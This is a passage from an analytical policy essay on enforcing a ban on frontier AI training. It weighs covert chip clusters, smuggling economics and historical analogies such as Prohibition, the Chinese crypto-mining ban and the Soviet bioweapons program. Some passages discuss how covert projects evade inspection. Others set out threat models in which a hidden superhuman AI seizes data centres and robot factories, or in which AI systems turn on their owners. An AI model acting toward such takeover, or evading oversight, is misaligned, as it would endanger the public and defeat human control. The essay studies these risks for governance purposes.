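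Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the yearly chance that a Chinese mine would be found, but many miners evidently thought it was low. Beijing had denounced digital currencies several times and then relaxed its rules, so some smaller operators switched off for a few weeks in 2021 and started again once they thought the danger had passed.

### Why a training cluster is different

Ben kept most of his machines after the ban partly because they could earn money as soon as he plugged them in. They produced a currency he could sell abroad for dollars, which is valuable in a country that restricts moving money out. His buyers didn't need to know where the coins came from.

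The owner of a secret training cluster may earn nothing until the run is finished. Suppose police find each hidden site at a constant rate of 1 per year, so that about 63 percent are discovered within twelve months. A cryptocurrency miner who plans to operate for a year can expect to collect about 63 percent of a year's income. Someone whose training run takes a year has a 37 percent chance of completing it, and a half-trained model may be worth little to him. The gap between the two is much smaller if the run takes only two weeks.

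Mining is also easy to divide. Each machine needs little contact with the others, so a miner can spread them across buildings, a few hundred in each, without losing much output. A large training run normally needs its chips to exchange data constantly over fast links. Miners were also used to moving. Before the ban, many trucked their machines between Xinjiang and Sichuan every year to follow the cheapest power, and Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent over the rainy season of 2020.

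This suggests that a training ban would deter private owners more than the mining ban did, at least if it were enforced as strictly. Miners also had an unusually good alternative, since they could legally do the same work in another country.

The ban on Bitcoin mining raised the reward for miners who ignored it, which should worry supporters of a training ban. Bitcoin's network issues new coins at a roughly constant rate, however many people are mining. When 38 percent of the world's hashrate disappeared, each remaining machine could earn about 60 percent more coins once the network had adjusted. A secret training run would likewise become more valuable if everyone else stopped, though no one knows by how much.

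The ban also caused resale prices for mining machines to collapse, because so many Chinese miners tried to sell at once. The model of punishing buyers predicts such a fall, but prices for smuggled B300 servers rose in 2026. Mining machines, however, were legal to trade and already in the country in large numbers. A training ban might create a similar glut among developers who had bought their chips legally. In China, where the chips are scarce, demand would have to fall much further to create one.

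### Alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. Drinking them remained legal, and people could keep and serve at home what they had bought before the ban. In 1930 the Supreme Court ruled that buying a drink was not a federal crime either. Ordinary drinkers therefore faced almost no risk of punishment under federal law. Some states went further, but the federal ban targeted supply, as today's export controls do.

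Since there are no sales records from Prohibition, economists have had to estimate alcohol consumption indirectly. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses deaths from alcoholism and from cirrhosis of the liver, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. It estimates how each of these moved with consumption when alcohol was legal, then uses those relationships to infer consumption during Prohibition. By these estimates, consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level but recovered within several years to 60 or 70 percent.

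The initial fall was therefore about twice as large as the lasting one. Smugglers and illegal distillers needed time to organize, and chip smuggling also took a while to grow. In late 2023, a year after the first broad US controls, an analysis from the Center for a New American Security still described smuggling as relatively low, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024. Demand for AI chips was growing fast in those years, so better smuggling networks explain only part of the increase. But a count taken soon after a new ban would probably make the ban look more effective than it will be later.

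Later research suggested a smaller lasting effect. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2004) compared cirrhosis deaths across states that had gone dry at different times and concluded that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 percent. Deaths were already falling before 1920, so simply comparing the years before and after would count part of that earlier decline as an effect of Prohibition. The estimate does not directly measure the change in drinking, because cirrhosis mostly kills long-term heavy drinkers, who may have been the least willing to stop.

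The slow recovery in drinking after repeal is also hard to reconcile with a large effect. Miron and Zwiebel found that consumption stayed about the same immediately after repeal and took roughly a decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. If the ban had still been suppressing a third of all drinking in 1933, consumption would probably have rebounded faster, although the Depression and new alcohol taxes may have delayed it.

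Prohibition therefore gives some idea of what a government can achieve by pursuing only suppliers. Alcohol consumption fell by perhaps a third while the ban lasted, and possibly by much less. Prohibition is little evidence of how much penalties for drinkers would have added to that drop.

### Penalties for possessing drugs

Drug laws punish buyers, and several American states have reduced those penalties while keeping drug sales illegal. If the threat of punishment had been holding demand down, drug use should have risen.

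Most of the evidence suggests that cannabis use rose very little when states removed criminal penalties. Johnston, O'Malley and Bachman (1981) followed national surveys of high-school seniors through the first wave of decriminalization in the 1970s and found no effect on use. Grucza and colleagues (2018), in *Cannabis decriminalization*, compared changes in five states that replaced criminal penalties with civil ones between 2008 and 2014 with changes in states that kept their laws. Drug arrests of young people fell by 75 percent, but the share of students who had used cannabis in the past month barely changed. The results are consistent with an increase of about 4 percent at most.

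By contrast, Miech and colleagues (2015) found that after California decriminalized cannabis possession in 2011, students there in their last year of high school became 25 percent more likely than their peers in other states to have used cannabis in the past month. But the maximum fine for possessing a small amount stayed at $100, and the main change was that possession no longer led to a criminal record. California had also just held a widely publicized vote on full legalization, which failed but may have changed how teenagers saw the drug.

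Oregon went much further in February 2021, when Measure 110 made possessing a small amount of heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine punishable by a fine of at most $100, which people could avoid by calling a health line. The state made possession a crime again in September 2024.

Researchers have mostly studied overdose deaths, which are better recorded than drug use. Spencer (2023) compared Oregon with a group of other states whose earlier death rates together resembled Oregon's, and attributed 182 additional deaths in 2021 to the measure, an increase of 23 percent. Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a similar method over the first year and found no clear effect. The main difficulty is that fentanyl, a very potent opioid, spread through Oregon's drug supply at about the same time. When Zoorob and colleagues (2024) accounted for its arrival, the association between the measure and deaths disappeared.

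Even the highest of these estimates would not show how many more people bought drugs, because deaths can also rise when the same users take something more dangerous. Oregon is therefore weak evidence about demand in either direction.

The low chance of being caught probably explains much of why the effect for cannabis is small. In 2010, American police made about 784,000 arrests for marijuana possession, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, and a government survey counted some 29 million people who had used the drug that year, which works out to fewer than three arrests per hundred users. If a user would pay $2,000 to avoid an arrest, the threat adds about $54 a year to the cost of using cannabis. Removing the threat is like a small discount, which should not change consumption much.

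It is only part of the explanation. Users may not know the law, and those who depend on a drug may not respond to a penalty even if they know about it. Decriminalization also leaves the supply illegal, so the price stays high and buyers still have to find a dealer. But the studies compare a small expected punishment with an even smaller one, so they can't show what a large one would do.

A cluster that a hundred people know about could face a much larger risk of discovery. In the example from the previous section, its owner had a 63 percent chance of being discovered in the first year and stood to lose $1.5 billion worth of servers. There would also be far fewer suspects to investigate. Police can't investigate 29 million cannabis users, but they could send a team to every building in the country that draws ten megawatts without an obvious reason. For the owner of five servers, if only three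 people know about his cluster, the yearly risk in the same example is about 3 percent, almost the same as the arrest rate for marijuana. The drug studies suggest that a risk of this size would deter few people, although the penalty could be much heavier.

### Beijing's curbs on Nvidia chips

China has also restricted the chips themselves. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but Beijing then limited imports of the chip and urged companies to avoid it. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing the New York Post, the Chinese authorities banned imports of several Nvidia models in May 2026 and stopped deliveries of 600,000 H200s in November. The chips piled up in Hong Kong warehouses.

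These measures made it harder to buy Nvidia chips legally but did not ban running them, so a company that already had a smuggled server faced no new risk of losing it. Beijing wanted companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and had no evident interest in tracking down their existing machines.

Black-market prices rose anyway, for other hardware as well as B300 servers. According to Thubron, the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. Official pressure to buy Chinese chips was evidently too weak to stop some customers from paying several times the American price.

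Beijing's pressure may still have affected black-market prices. It may have lowered them by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips of every kind, or raised them by stopping legal imports and sending other customers to smugglers. The 600,000 blocked H200s have about as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If even a tenth of their intended buyers turned to the black market, demand there would rise noticeably.

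Epoch AI found weak evidence that legal sales draw customers away from smugglers. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, but it is unclear whether that demand recovered after Beijing intervened.

American enforcement was changing at the same time. US prosecutors brought the Supermicro case in March 2026. That November, Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad and Beijing stopped the H200s. Either government's actions, or the rapid growth in Chinese AI use, could account for much of the price increase. The order of events points somewhat toward Washington. By the end of 2025, Beijing had been limiting H20 imports for months, yet a B300 server still cost only about 15 percent more in China than in the United States. The first big price jump came after the Supermicro prosecution. But the H20 is a much weaker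 chip, and its buyers may never have considered a B300. Beijing's later curbs covered more models, but they came too close to the American measures for anyone to separate their effects using prices alone.

Nobody can tell how much demand Beijing's pressure removed without a count of the servers sold. Even a count would not show how customers respond to the threat of arrest for using a server, because Beijing was pressing them to buy something else.

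## Which buyers would remain

No past ban shows directly how chip buyers would respond to the threat of arrest, so their response has to be inferred from what they want the chips for. A chatbot company, a university laboratory, a fraud ring and a defense ministry could all pay $3 million for the same B300 server today. Under a training ban, some of them could get what they wanted legally, and hiding the server would be a far greater burden for some than for others.

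The table uses the hiding costs, k, from the earlier examples of a 500-server cluster and a five-server cluster. Those costs were based on guesses about informants, so the differences between buyers matter more than the amounts.

| Buyer | Purpose | Legal alternative under MIRI's draft | k per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service companies | Running models for customers | Registered servers | $9.3 million |
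| Universities and ordinary firms | Research, data analysis, small models | Registered servers, or up to 16 H100e unregistered | $0.6 million |
| Criminals | Models that nobody monitors | Downloaded models on up to 16 H100e | None below the limit |
| Private developers of advanced AI | Training past the limit | None | $9.3 million |
| States | Military and political advantage | None for training past the limit | Little on their own territory |

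### Companies and universities

A company that serves customers wants the cheapest way to run a model. Under MIRI's draft, that would be a server bought at the US list price of about $0.55 million and put in a registered data center. A cap on chip production would raise the legal price, but that price would have to rise more than sixfold before even the small hidden cluster, at $3.6 million per server, could compete. Smugglers would then pay more for their stock too. These companies would have little reason to stay in the black market unless governments rationed chips so tightly that some firms could get none at any price.

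A company might still want smuggled chips to train a better model than its competitors can offer, but that model would be difficult to sell. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Investors also became more interested in Chinese technology companies. DeepSeek won this attention by publishing its work. The owner of a secret model could not publish without explaining where the model came from. Inspectors could compare it with a list of lawful models, because every new training run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval.

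The company could claim that it had only written better software around an old model. Some would probably get away with this if the improvement was modest, but then it would hardly be worth the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A company that secretly trained at twice the legal limit would have used less computing than went into either of these models, which anyone can download for free. It would need better methods or a much larger run to have anything worth selling.

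The commercial buyers most likely to stay are those who can profit from a model without showing it to anyone. A hedge fund could trade on a secret model's forecasts, and outsiders would see only that it was making money. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Such firms are rich, though there may not be many of them.

Universities mostly buy on a smaller scale. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese procurement records would fill seven eight-chip servers, and MIRI's draft would let a laboratory keep one eight-chip H100 server without registering it. Larger projects could use a registered center, but the university would lose privacy there. A laboratory that works for the Chinese military would not want American inspectors reading the code for its training runs, so some demand that looks academic would survive for the same reasons as a state's demand.

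Ordinary firms may also dislike being watched. One critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A objects that its monitoring would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, and that those governments could easily drop the promised privacy protections. MIRI's draft would also put inspectors inside data centers. Some firms doing lawful work might pay extra for unmonitored chips. But for most, the 16 H100e they could keep on their own premises would probably be enough to run a downloaded model in private.

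### Criminals and private developers

Criminals who want AI for fraud or hacking need models without safeguards, running on machines whose operator will not report them. They do not need a large cluster, because OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single H100-class chip, and stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model takes only a little extra training. A gang with one eight-chip H100 server would be within the limit on unmonitored hardware, though it would be breaking other laws. A training ban would therefore barely affect its demand for chips, which is small anyway.

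A gang might eventually want a better model than those anyone can download. Stealing a company's model, or paying one of the company's employees to misuse it, would usually be cheaper than training one.

Private developers are harder to rule out as buyers. Some founders and researchers have spent their careers trying to build superhuman AI, and a few of them are billionaires. The large cluster in the example, which had 10,000 H100e and cost $1.5 billion, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in about 116 days. If the owner took six months to install the machines and the detection rate was 1 per year throughout, he would have a 44 percent chance of finishing. Someone who cared only about the model might accept those odds despite the 56 percent chance of prison.

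Even then, his secret model might give him no advantage, because it would have to beat GPT-4 and the much larger models that followed it, which would all stay legal to run. Better algorithms would help, but he would have to develop them himself if the draft's research restrictions worked. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and they want inspectors to interview these people. If several well-known researchers became unreachable, somebody would probably ask why.

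Few private groups could overcome these obstacles, but each one that did would buy a lot of chips. A group that wanted 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about a fiftieth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. Its best option might be to move somewhere the police would leave it alone.

### When the host state cooperates

A state that wants a secret cluster controls the police who would otherwise look for it. It can make staff live on site, keep the power station's records secret and jail anyone who talks. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* relays a Reuters report on a project of this kind. In a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype machine for making advanced chips. It filled nearly an entire factory floor. They finished it in early 2025, and Reuters reported its existence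 that December.

States can also pay more than private buyers, though not all can pay any price. At $3 million per B300 server, 100,000 H100e would cost $15 billion. That is about 6 percent of China's official annual defense budget, but more than Iran spends on its entire military. If smugglers charged more, it would hardly matter to China, but Iran could become unable to afford a project of this size.

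But Beijing would not need smugglers, because China makes its own AI chips and the government could set some aside before an agreement took effect. The AI Futures Project assumes this in its estimate of how much a state could hide. The United States could do the same more easily. The most dangerous covert projects might therefore add nothing to the demand for smuggled chips, and a count of black-market sales would miss them. State buyers in the black market would mostly be governments without a chip industry. One Shenzhen seller already had customers from Russia and Iran.

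A host state can also protect a private buyer, which greatly lowers his costs. It may want to share the results, or local officials may take his money, as some Chinese officials did from Bitcoin miners. Suppose the smuggler's price has doubled to $6 million per server. In a country whose police want to find the large cluster, a detection rate of 1 per year adds about $18 million per server in expected losses, for a full price of more than $24 million. If the police have agreed not to look and nobody else can act against the machines, the full price falls back to $6 million. The buyer's only remaining obstacle, like a Chinese company's today, is getting the chips.

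If the complicit state is a member of the agreement, it still has to deceive the other members. They can look for large sites by satellite, and the draft allows a member to demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious place. Refusing one would strengthen the suspicion. A government that never signed could build a training cluster openly.

Scher and colleagues see countries outside the agreement and covert state projects inside it as the two main threats to it. They expect most countries to join, because the United States and China would both press them to and could offer security and access to AI infrastructure in return. For countries that don't join, the draft starts with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions and, if those fail, disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues think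 a US–China agreement without worldwide enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next most advanced developer caught up.

In a country that stayed out, the regime would again only ban the supply of chips, and buyers deterred elsewhere might move there, as Chinese cryptocurrency miners moved to Kazakhstan. But the ban would be much stricter than the present one. China, where most smuggled chips now go, would help stop the shipments, and a country outside the regime would have to get its chips past both of the countries that dominate chip design and production.

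The threat of force could also restore some of the cost that owners avoid where no local police would seize their servers. In the earlier formula, an air strike or an act of sabotage would add as much to the cost of a server as a police seizure at the same yearly rate. But owners would have to believe the threat, and the critic of Plan A points out that AI offers no signal as clear as a missile launch, which radar can confirm within minutes. Governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree about how dangerous a project is. A ban based on cluster size makes this easier, because once inspectors or spies find the chips, they can count them without agreeing on what a model might do.

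### Why a halt could raise the prize

While large AI training is legal, a lead is expensive to gain and does not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A covert project with a tiny fraction of the world's chips could not get ahead, because legal developers with far more chips would keep improving their models.

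Once those developers stop, the covert project only has to surpass the level they had reached. It can spend years doing so, and if it succeeds, it keeps its lead until somebody discovers it and catches up. The same chips are therefore worth more to a cheat after a halt than before. A government that would never have bought 100,000 H100e to compete with American companies might buy them to overtake companies that had promised to halt large training runs.

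Plan A is partly an attempt to avoid this. *Introducing Plan A* describes the United States and China raising the permitted level of AI ability together and making the resulting models available to everyone. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the plan, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones.

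In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open research questions, the forecasters' best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to get through an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Their 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio held for each further tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would take 36 times as long, or 36 years to do what a leading company could do in one.

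The forecasters estimate that a hidden project would take a little over a decade, much less than this arithmetic suggests. One likely reason is that a covert project can learn from legal research, which Plan A would require companies to publish. They accept that algorithms will spread this way. They want most progress to come from adding chips instead, because a hidden project can copy a published method but not a data center.

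Unlike Plan A, MIRI's draft restricts the research that a covert project could copy, so the project would have to make its own discoveries with a small staff and few chips. It would progress more slowly than under Plan A, but it would not need to progress as far.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, a reader asked why the world should not destroy the factories and specialized machines that make advanced chips. This more drastic halt would be a variant of what the forecasters call Plan S, an indefinite halt to all frontier AI progress. They replied that it might be as good as Plan A or better, but that covert projects would worry them more. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but it might bring more if the supply chain had been destroyed.

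The reply describes a scenario set in 2040, in which talks on how to restart AI safely are dragging on with no agreement in sight. The covert project has made its algorithms ten or even a hundred times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years after that. The forecasters said it was not obvious how such a situation would turn out.

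The reader was less afraid of a secret project. He thought espionage had a better than 70 percent chance of exposing it, and that governments serious enough to destroy their own chip factories would bomb it. He also asked what the project could do with its lead. In Plan A's world of giant data centers and robot factories, a hidden AI that was smarter than its rivals might take control of some of those facilities and have an army at once. In a world without advanced chips or robots, it would have to build an industry first, and other countries would see it happening. An AI that could win by hacking or by advising generals might not need an industry, but his argument is some reason to think that the project's largest possible gains would take longer to achieve.

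MIRI's draft lies somewhere between these two plans. It stops training past the limit but keeps existing chips and data centers, so the coalition could start training again if it caught someone cheating. With thousands of times as many chips, it might overtake the cheater within weeks or months. The cheater's lead is therefore worth less than in a world without chip factories, which the same reader thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Restarting would end the agreement, though. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

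Plan A has a similar problem. Its legal developers pause in the mid-2030s, when their models match top human experts, and the hidden project can then catch up. The scenario ends this pause in about 2040, but according to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan lets it continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out by then how to make more powerful systems safe. A covert project would then be trying to match models that had stopped improving, as it would under MIRI's draft, but those models would be much more capable and the world would have far more chips. Plan A postpones the time when cheating is most valuable, perhaps until governments have better ways of detecting it.

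### Whether a frightened government would cheat

The argument so far has assumed that a government would want superintelligence, but MIRI's case for the ban is that whoever built it with current methods would probably die along with everyone else. A leader who believed that would have no more reason to build it secretly than openly. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip factories also doubted that Washington or Beijing would attempt a covert project after going that far, since both would be afraid of AI.

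Kokotajlo argues that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous than AI to the country that owns them, because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their owners under current conditions. He adds that superintelligence could end American democracy, because it would be as useful in domestic politics as against foreign enemies. He offers this as a reason for Americans to want a deal, but that domestic usefulness could also give a ruler who hoped to stay in power for life a reason to cheat.

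It takes a stronger fear of catastrophe to stop a government from cheating on a halt than to make it sign one. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough for leaders to support a halt. If a leader values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and a catastrophe at −300, then with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a secret project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 60. He would go ahead even if every other country complied. He might still prefer a halt to an open race, which he could lose. At 10 percent, fear alone would stop him only if he thought a catastrophe was more than nine times as bad as sole control was good.

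With an even chance of catastrophe, the project is worth −100, so he should not start it. But suppose he suspects that a rival is cheating, that the rival's success would be worth −200 to him, and that he is confident of finishing first if he starts now. If the rival is certainly cheating and he does nothing, he faces an even chance of −200 and −300, or −250 on average. Starting his own project at −100 then looks better, even though he expects it to end in catastrophe half the time. With these numbers, he would start if he thought the chance that his rival was cheating exceeded 40 percent.

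The values are invented, and most people would put human extinction well below −300. But they illustrate why one commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario said that getting each government to hold back is a significantly higher bar when it knows the other could act in secret. Another commenter argued that each side always gains by slightly exceeding the agreed limit, however dangerous both think AI is, and that fear only makes them agree on a lower limit, which they would still exceed. This is overstated if the danger begins just above the limit. But a government could tell itself that a small violation was safe, and MIRI deliberately sets its limits well below the level it thinks dangerous.

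Governments may also never become that frightened. The critic of Plan A doubts that a confident China would come to share the forecasters' view of what AI can do. If they did agree to a halt, the leaders who signed it would presumably be more worried than today's, but their successors over the following decades might not be.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union secretly violated a ban on biological weapons, which could also have killed its own people. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how Moscow greatly expanded its existing program after signing.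 Moscow set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to do civilian work such as making vaccines.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole program employed about 60,000 people at its height. In wartime, a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year. Other institutes worked on smallpox and plague and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

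The motives are still partly unclear, because Russia keeps its military archives closed and historians depend on former participants and a few party documents. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biologist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that the country was falling behind. The program also gave scientists money and careers when Soviet biology was recovering from decades of political interference. Many of those involved did not believe that the Americans had stopped. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought this was a deception.

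The Soviet case only partly fits the argument that a halt makes a secret project more valuable. A secret monopoly may have appealed to some Soviet planners, but the people Alibek describes thought they were keeping up with a rival who was also cheating. They are like the leader in the example who starts his own project because he suspects that someone else has one.

The Biological Weapons Convention did nothing to correct them, because it provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) documents at least 66 deaths. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the truth but had no right to visit the site, and some Western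 scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Western governments learned the real extent of the Soviet program only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. If the program employed an average of 30,000 people over 15 years, the earlier example's rate of 1 percent per person per year would have produced about 4,500 leaks. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and émigrés had passed on some fragments before 1989. Even so, a police state can evidently keep the rate far below 1 percent, and a hidden cluster needs only a few hundred people, which makes informants a less reliable way to detect one.

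Inspections might have made a difference. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw enough to conclude that the work was military, although their hosts denied it. Alibek visited American sites that December, found no weapons program and realized he had been wrong. Similar visits in the 1970s could have removed one motive for the Soviet program. Inspectors could have missed things, since the Soviet hosts hid what they could and the main military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners even after 1991. MIRI's draft, with its registers and permanent inspectors, would still be much harder to evade than the convention was.

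The danger to its own people did not stop the Soviet program either. After the Sverdlovsk accident, Moscow moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk and enlarged it. But Soviet leaders knew that an anthrax leak could not overthrow their government or kill everyone in the country. The case is therefore better evidence of how a state behaves when it distrusts a rival it cannot inspect than of how it would behave if it feared its own weapon. The United States had signed the same convention, which had no means of verification, and kept its offensive program closed.

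The Soviet Union also did not need a black market, because it could grow anthrax from its own cultures in its own fermenters. By contrast, a government without advanced chip factories would have to buy tens of thousands of chips abroad.

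## Whether organized crime and state procurement networks would supply them

That government, or a private developer who meant to train past the limit, would need a seller who could deliver thousands of chips and keep the sale secret. Most sellers of smuggled chips in China today are traders and brokers. Many would probably quit if selling to any customer could send them to prison, and the remaining buyers would then depend on whoever took over the trade.

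### What smugglers charge for risk

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman explained in *Risks and Prices* (1986), a study of American drug enforcement, that dealers in an illegal good charge so much because they want to make a profit and enforcement exposes them to both costs and personal danger. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, compare dealers to miners and deep-sea divers, who earn more than construction workers doing similar work in safer places. The part of the price that compensates the dealer for the danger is called the risk premium.

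The premium a smuggler charges per unit for the risk of prison depends on how many units he sells. Suppose he wants $1 million for each expected year in prison, and each year he runs a 10 percent risk of a ten-year sentence. He then needs an extra $1 million a year to stay in business. If he sells five servers a year, that adds $200,000 to the price of each, but if he sells a hundred, it adds only $10,000. In drug dealing, likewise, street dealers collectively earn most of the money because each spreads his risk over very few grams, although people higher up have the largest individual incomes.

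In an earlier paper (1998), Caulkins and Reuter attributed about a quarter of the American retail price of cocaine to the risk of prison and about a third to the risk of injury or death. For chip smugglers, compensation for both risks had to fit within the 15 percent premium of late 2025.

The theory has a mixed record. Caulkins and Reuter think an American cocaine seller's risk of prison plausibly rose more than fivefold between 1985 and 2005, yet the price of cocaine fell by three quarters. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, conclude that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but find little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. Caulkins and Reuter suspect that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at breaking one up. If that holds for chips, a training ban would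 be more effective in America and Europe, where the market for forbidden training would start from nothing, than in China, where dozens of distributors already know their customers.

### What organized crime sells

A profitable illegal trade does not always attract organized crime. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Economics and Criminal Enterprise* (1967) that the main business of organized crime is often extortion from other criminals. An illegal bookmaker is an ideal victim. Customers have to be able to find him, so racketeers can too. He also takes in cash every day and cannot complain to the police.

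Reuter examined bookmaking, illegal lotteries and loan-sharking in New York for his book *Disorganized Crime* (1983) and found mostly small businesses that the Mafia did not control. They stayed small because every employee or customer was a possible witness, and because they could not advertise, borrow from a bank or enforce a contract in court. The Mafia served them mainly by settling disputes.

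Chip smuggling is already a large enough trade to interest a crime syndicate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, which would have cost over $14 billion in the United States at about $30,000 per H100. Americans spent about $24 billion on cocaine in 2016, according to the RAND Corporation's *What America's Users Spend on Illegal Drugs* (2019). Markups on cocaine are far higher, which is part of the reason gangsters prefer it. A chip dealer in Shenzhen also has little use for a gangster, since he can sign contracts, use escrow and call the police.

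A use ban would change that. A dealer whose customer refused to pay would need someone else to collect the debt, and the customer would need someone to guarantee delivery. The hidden cluster would also be an even better target for extortion than Schelling's bookmaker, because it stays in one place for years and may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some buyers would fear extortion more than the police. If a gang found the 500-server cluster from the earlier example and demanded $250 million for its silence, the owner's hiding costs would rise by $500,000 per server.

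Organized crime could also reduce sales by monopolizing the trade. In *A Defense of Organized Crime?* (1973), the economist James Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist charges more and sells less than competing dealers would, which is an advantage if the good is harmful. By that reasoning, a training ban might work better if one gang controlled chip smuggling than if fifty independent traders did. But a gang powerful enough to keep out competitors could probably also bribe the police to leave its customers alone, which would lower their cost of hiding.

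### Traders, insiders and their profits

Most of the people American prosecutors have charged had ordinary careers. Fortune (2025) reports on an indictment that describes one defendant as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. Another defendant was in the United States on a student visa. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, writes about a marketing executive from New York and his business partner.

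The smugglers did not need specialized criminal skills. According to The Wire China, a company called Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards, each able to connect up to eight H100s, from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million. Hao Global's representative told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, though the real buyer was in Shenzhen. An international courier company collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

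Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, describes such networks as a well-organized ecosystem rather than the work of opportunists. He cites the Supermicro case and another in which three people allegedly used false certificates to order 750 servers worth about $170 million. These networks were organized like export businesses, with paperwork and intermediaries. Such organization would be less useful against a regime that tracked every chip from the factory to a registered building.

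Reports of dealers' profits are harder to assess. The $15 million a month mentioned earlier comes from one anonymous trader, who told the New York Post about friends in the business, according to 世界新聞網. He expected the boom to last only another two or three months, because he thought dealers could sell only the chips Nvidia had already shipped. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that resellers in Shenzhen had already run out of B300 servers and buyers were having to settle for older chips.

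Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that one group made about $21 million by sending 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers, or roughly $280,000 per server. By late 2026, the gap between the American and Chinese prices of a server was nearly nine times that amount. The group may have sold before prices rose, or middlemen may have taken most of the markup.

Many brokers earn nothing. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026) follows one who spent two months looking for B300 servers without completing a deal. He worked for a financier who was also a middleman. He searched public customs and tax records for trading companies that had suddenly paid large tax bills, a sign that they might have bought servers. Police could use the same records to look for illegal sellers.

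### Stolen servers

Signs of professional crime are clearer at the American end of the trade. On August 29, 2026, a truck bearing the logo of a food transport company collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, bound for Texas. The pallets never arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* reports that investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County. The police have not confirmed the load's value or which products it contained, according to RedState's *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026).

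Other thieves have used force. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* (2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation of two thefts in which a driver disabled the security car escorting a truck. One driver rammed the car from behind, and the other spun it off the road. Investigators think the truck drivers were accomplices. WIRED could not confirm the attacks with five law enforcement agencies, but two freight-security specialists corroborated them.

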